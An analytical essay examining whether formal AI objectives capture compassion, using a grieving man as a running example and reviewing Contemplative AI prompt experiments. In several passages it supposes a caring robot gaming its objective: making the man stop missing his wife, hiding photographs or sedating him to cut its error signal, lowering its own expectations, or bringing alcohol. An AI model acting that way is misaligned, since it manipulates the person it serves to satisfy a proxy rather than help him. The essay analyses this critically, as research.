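*What is compassion and how can we measure it?* gives a psychological definition of compassion with five elements: recognizing suffering, understanding that everyone suffers, feeling for the person, tolerating the discomfort this brings, and being motivated to relieve the suffering. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) draws on Buddhist texts to describe compassion as an orientation towards reducing suffering, which in its fullest form reaches all beings without favoritism. It also describes two ways of falling short: "cold wisdom", which is understanding that doesn't lead to compassionate action, and "dumb compassion", which is self-sacrificing help without insight into what causes the distress.

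Together these definitions suggest five criteria for an objective:

- **Noticing.** The score gets worse when the recipient suffers, even if nothing else about his situation changes.
- **Own sake.** His suffering counts in itself, and not only because relieving it serves some other aim of the helper's.
- **Readiness to act.** The helper accepts some cost to relieve it.
- **Reach.** The concern extends beyond the people the helper was built to favor.
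- **Judgment.** The helper can tell what would relieve the suffering, and when to do nothing.

Feeling for the person isn't on the list, because whether a machine could feel anything is a separate question that no formula settles.

Leaving the man alone may well be the right choice. The criteria concern why the robot leaves him alone and whether it would act if he got worse.

### The objectives applied to a grieving man

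Suppose a grieving man sits in his chair all day, and a robot tries to help him by inferring his goals from his behavior. Its list of possible goals contains making tea, going to bed and gardening, and sitting still has a probability of 0.05 per step under each. Because sitting still is equally likely under all three, the robot still gives each goal a probability of one third after a month. If the designer adds "stay in the chair" to the list, and sitting still has a probability of 0.9 per step under that goal, the robot gives it a probability above 99.9% after three steps and concludes that he already has what he wants. Neither calculation includes his grief. If he starts drinking heavily, the robot infers that he wants to drink and brings him alcohol.

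An assistance game does better because the shared reward can include anything he cares about, including his own pain. Suppose company is worth 3 to him if he secretly wants it and −2 if he doesn't, the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that he wants it, and answering a question lowers his reward by 1. Sitting with him is then worth −0.5 on average, asking first −0.1, and leaving him alone 0. The robot therefore leaves him alone, as a considerate friend might for the same reason. But if he stops eating, the robot's response depends on its model of him. If it treats his behavior as a guide to his preferences, it will conclude that he prefers not to eat and stop offering meals.

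A weighted sum of rewards includes suffering only if the recipient's reward does, and in most of the experiments that reward consisted of points for things like apples and coins. The agents in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* came closer to including suffering, because a partner's distress could affect their own condition. A robot like that would respond if the man became dehydrated, but it could miss months of grief if his bodily measures all stayed in their healthy ranges.

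Expected free energy does account for his loss, because it scores observations by how well they match his preferences. If his preferences assign a probability of 0.99 to his wife being at breakfast, her absence has a surprise of 4.61 every morning. Nothing the robot does can bring her back, so this term has no effect on its choices unless the robot can change his preferences. If it could lower that 0.99 to 0.5, the surprise would fall to 0.69, so the objective would reward the robot for making him stop missing her.

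Measures of options barely change when the man's wife dies. If he could reach 9 rooms before her death, he still can, so his empowerment is still 3.17 bits. His effective empowerment is lower, but the robot could raise it by getting him to wander around the house. His goal-attainment power falls slightly. If 5 of 100 listed goals involved his wife and he can still reach the other 95 for certain, he has lost 0.07 bits. He would lose the same amount if the five goals were to watch five different television channels.

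All of the objectives make a helper ready to act, though a helper with no interests of its own never has to give anything up. Heitzig and Potham's objective does best on reach because it covers everyone and favors the least powerful. Most of the others cover only those the designer has added.

It is harder to tell whether an objective values someone for his own sake. A positive weight on the man's outcome makes that outcome an end in the calculation, so the robot would help even if it gained nothing else. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that such systems still aren't intrinsically motivated to benefit people, because their programming depends on other humans' choices. But outside causes alone can't rule out intrinsic motivation, since a parent's love also has causes the parent didn't choose. A more practical worry is that a company could change the weight at any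 time without asking the man. The paper also warns that an AI companion's outward behavior may lead people to believe it has their best interests at heart and won't betray them.

### Suffering as the agent's own error signal

Laukkonen and colleagues propose an objective that does have a place for suffering. Their approach, Contemplative AI, combines four principles: mindfulness (monitoring one's own reasoning), emptiness (treating beliefs and goals as provisional), non-duality (loosening the boundary between self and other) and boundless care. For the last of these, they suggest that an agent treat others' suffering as its own error signal, and illustrate the idea with a formula from active inference, which can be rearranged as:

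$$F_{\text{care}} = D_{KL}\left[q(s,w,u)\,\|\,p(s,w \mid u)\,p(u)\right] - \mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln p(o \mid s,w,\gamma_w)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's own state, $w$ is others' wellbeing, $u$ is a course of action and $o$ is what the agent observes. The agent's beliefs are $q$ and its model of the world is $p$. The first term grows as the agent's beliefs move away from what it expected, and the second grows as those beliefs explain its observations less well, so the score is high when expectations and observations disagree. The precision $\gamma_w$ sets how much weight the agent gives to signs of others' wellbeing, and the proposal is to raise it for distress.

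In a simplified version, suppose the agent expects the man's wellbeing to be 10, with a precision of 1, but the signs indicate 2. The agent's final estimate is 6 if $\gamma_w$ is 1 and 2.8 if $\gamma_w$ is 9, so the higher precision keeps it from assuming that he is fine. With normally distributed errors, the remaining disagreement is $32\gamma_w/(1+\gamma_w)$, which rises from 16 to 28.8. The agent can reduce this disagreement by making him better off.

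The agent can also reduce the disagreement by expecting less. If it learns to expect 2 after watching him for a month, the disagreement disappears, and so does its reason to act. To keep that reason, the agent has to keep expecting people to be well, however often they aren't, and the formula doesn't require this. The principle of emptiness works against it, because an agent following that principle holds its expectations lightly. Lowering the precision of the expectation from 1 to 0.1 cuts the remaining disagreement from 28.8 to about 3.2.

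Grief raises a further problem, because the agent tries to reduce an error signal, and hiding the wife's photographs or sedating the man might reduce it fastest. The psychologists' definition includes tolerating one's own discomfort at someone else's suffering, and an agent built only to remove its own error has no reason to do that. Laukkonen and colleagues recognize that suffering is sometimes natural and necessary for a longer-term goal, as when raising a child. They propose building in benevolent goals at many scales of time and space so that the agent can weigh such cases, but the formula doesn't show how.

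### What the experiments tested

Laukkonen and colleagues only added instructions to prompts in their pilot experiment, and did not build an agent with this objective. They outline three ways to put the principles into AI systems: redesigning the architecture, writing the principles into a constitution that guides training, and rewarding contemplative steps in a model's reasoning.

Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o seven versions of each of 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful prompts. GPT-4o also graded the replies from 0 to 100.

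| Added instructions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Reflection on assumptions and possible harms | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 |

All the gains except the one for emptiness were statistically significant, and the combined prompt's gain was large, at 0.96 standard deviations. But the grading favored these prompts. Wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance made up 40% of the score, and the combined prompt told the model to demonstrate compassion. An average rise of 38 points on those three criteria would account for the whole gain, even if the replies were just as harmful as before. The experiment also lacked a control prompt that only asked the model to be careful. The closest was the prompt to reflect on assumptions and harms, which produced more than 60% of the combined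 prompt's gain.

The benchmark mainly tests how a model handles requests it should refuse, so it provides little evidence about whether the model notices suffering. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for psychological tricks to keep his girlfriend from leaving. Even without added instructions, the model refused and suggested healthier approaches. With the instructions, it also told him that relationships, like all things, are impermanent, which might not comfort someone in distress.

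*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 171-word contemplative prompt changed more than half of models' positions on a survey of worldviews. For example, the models agreed more with determinism and less with the idea that achievement is the purpose of life. These answers show that a prompt can change the opinions a model expresses, but they don't show how the model would treat someone in pain.

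*Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, a blog post by the pseudonymous developer Shimo, describes three models playing 20-round prisoner's dilemmas with the four principles in their instructions. Against an opponent that always defected, the smallest model cooperated in 19 rounds and lost 1 to 96, while the other two cooperated in only 4 or 5. Each model was run only once, so this is anecdotal, but the smallest model's result looks like dumb compassion. Sprigler (2026), who is adapting the approach for mental health, writes in *Toward Contemplative LLM* that it is still hard to assess systematically whether contemplative principles improve alignment.

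### Alignment methods as steps towards care

According to Christian, mainstream AI training has gradually moved towards care. When a designer writes a reward function, the person and the machine are like a manager and a subordinate. In inverse reinforcement learning, where the machine infers the reward from demonstrations and adopts it, they are more like a teacher and an apprentice. RLHF requires even less of the person, who only has to compare results. In 2017, researchers used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip in about an hour, although a backflip is hard to demonstrate or specify in numbers.

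This last step could matter for the grieving man, who can't describe or demonstrate a good way to live with his loss but might recognize one. However, standard RLHF relies on other people's comparisons, and Christian likens its output to the response a focus group would approve of most. The man would therefore get what raters prefer for bereaved people in general.

Christian doesn't think that adopting someone's goals is enough for care. People with limited movement can't demonstrate much of what they need, a good deal of care is help that nobody asked for, and carers sometimes have to refuse a request. If the man asks for a third bottle of whiskey, Christian's account suggests four possible grounds for refusing:

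- The robot has preferences of its own, or its makers', that rule it out.
- His future self would be grateful.
- Drinking conflicts with a higher purpose of his, such as looking after his daughter.
- It is bad for him, whatever he wants.

Christian doesn't choose among these, and they can conflict. If the man has decided after long and sober thought that he would rather drink than live longer, the fourth still supports refusing but the third may not. Christian also cites research showing that wanting and liking are separate systems in the brain, so reaching for the bottle isn't even good evidence that the man enjoys drinking.

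Christian thinks true care also requires accepting people as they are, and empowering them to care for each other and to stop needing the carer. The counterexample is E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine feeds and houses everyone but has strong infants killed because they would be unhappy in its world. Acceptance means the robot shouldn't treat the man's grief as a fault to correct. Empowering him might mean making it easy for his sister to visit, so that the robot doesn't become the only one he talks to.

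### The argument that care is not optimization

In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) builds on Christian's account but argues that a better target wouldn't be enough. Rousse treats care as a set of skills that people keep only by practicing them: letting something new matter to them, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and coordinating with others to look after it. Care in this sense is broader than compassion and morally neutral, since drug cartels also care about their operations.

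The argument has two parts. First, people's values aren't fully formed before they care about things, so a system can't just collect those values and optimize for them. The man doesn't yet know what his life without his wife will be about, and a robot that estimates his preferences now may be estimating something that hasn't formed. Second, optimizing for him can stop those preferences from forming. If the robot answers the condolence letters, chooses the headstone and schedules his visitors, it removes chances for him to discover what still matters to him. Rousse calls this catering, as opposed to caring.

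In an earlier essay in *Care at the Edge of Automation*, Rousse (2025) asks more broadly whether people can tend to what matters while trying to optimize and control it. The examples include friendships treated as a series of transactions and medicine that reduces patients to their biochemistry. These are weak evidence against optimization itself, because they could equally show people optimizing the wrong thing. The argument about catering is stronger, because it applies even when the system has correctly identified what someone wants.

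An objective could also reward the practice of care, but the score for it would be another proxy. For example, Rousse suggests asking whether a system supports or replaces a user's own efforts to put concerns into words. A robot that scored itself on this by counting the letters the man wrote unaided would refuse to help on a day when he couldn't face writing one.

### Whether a functional model is enough

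Supporters of formal models can accept much of this criticism. Any consistent way of caring maximizes some objective, even if that objective just gives 1 point for doing what an attentive carer would do and 0 for anything else. So the claim that care is not optimization can't be about behavior alone. If a robot brings soup on the day the man is ready to eat and stays away on the days he isn't, he gets the help he needs however the robot chose what to do. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise argue that functional analogues of contemplative insight may be enough to improve alignment. A good model might also detect signs of despair that an exhausted relative would miss.

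The strongest counterargument is that nobody can write that objective down before meeting the man. Suppose he can't bear anyone moving his wife's chair. A human carer who sees his face when a visitor moves it may change what she is trying to do for him. A robot with a fixed objective can only treat his reaction as evidence about a quantity its designer has already chosen. In an assistance game, the robot may learn from that evidence that the chair matters, but it can't learn a need that no setting of the reward function's parameters can express.

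The dispute is partly about whether a fixed objective can be broad enough to capture compassion, and a study could test this. Researchers could freeze a helper's objective but let it keep learning about each person, then have it support bereaved people for months, including people whose circumstances its designers hadn't anticipated. Human carers who were free to revise their aims would support a comparison group. Later, people who knew the recipients well would judge how the recipients had fared, without knowing who had helped them.

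It would be good evidence for the functional view if the frozen objective did as well as the human carers in the unusual cases, and continued to do so when the helper became a stronger optimizer. It would be evidence against that view if failures kept occurring in cases where what mattered became clear only during the care, and if each new term in the objective fixed one such case while others kept appearing at the same rate.

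Testing Rousse's claim that catering weakens people's ability to care requires a different comparison, between people who have used a catering assistant for months and similar people who haven't. If the claim is right, the first group will be worse at saying what matters to them, committing to it and keeping promises to one another. Laukkonen and colleagues, Christian and Rousse don't report a study that makes either comparison.
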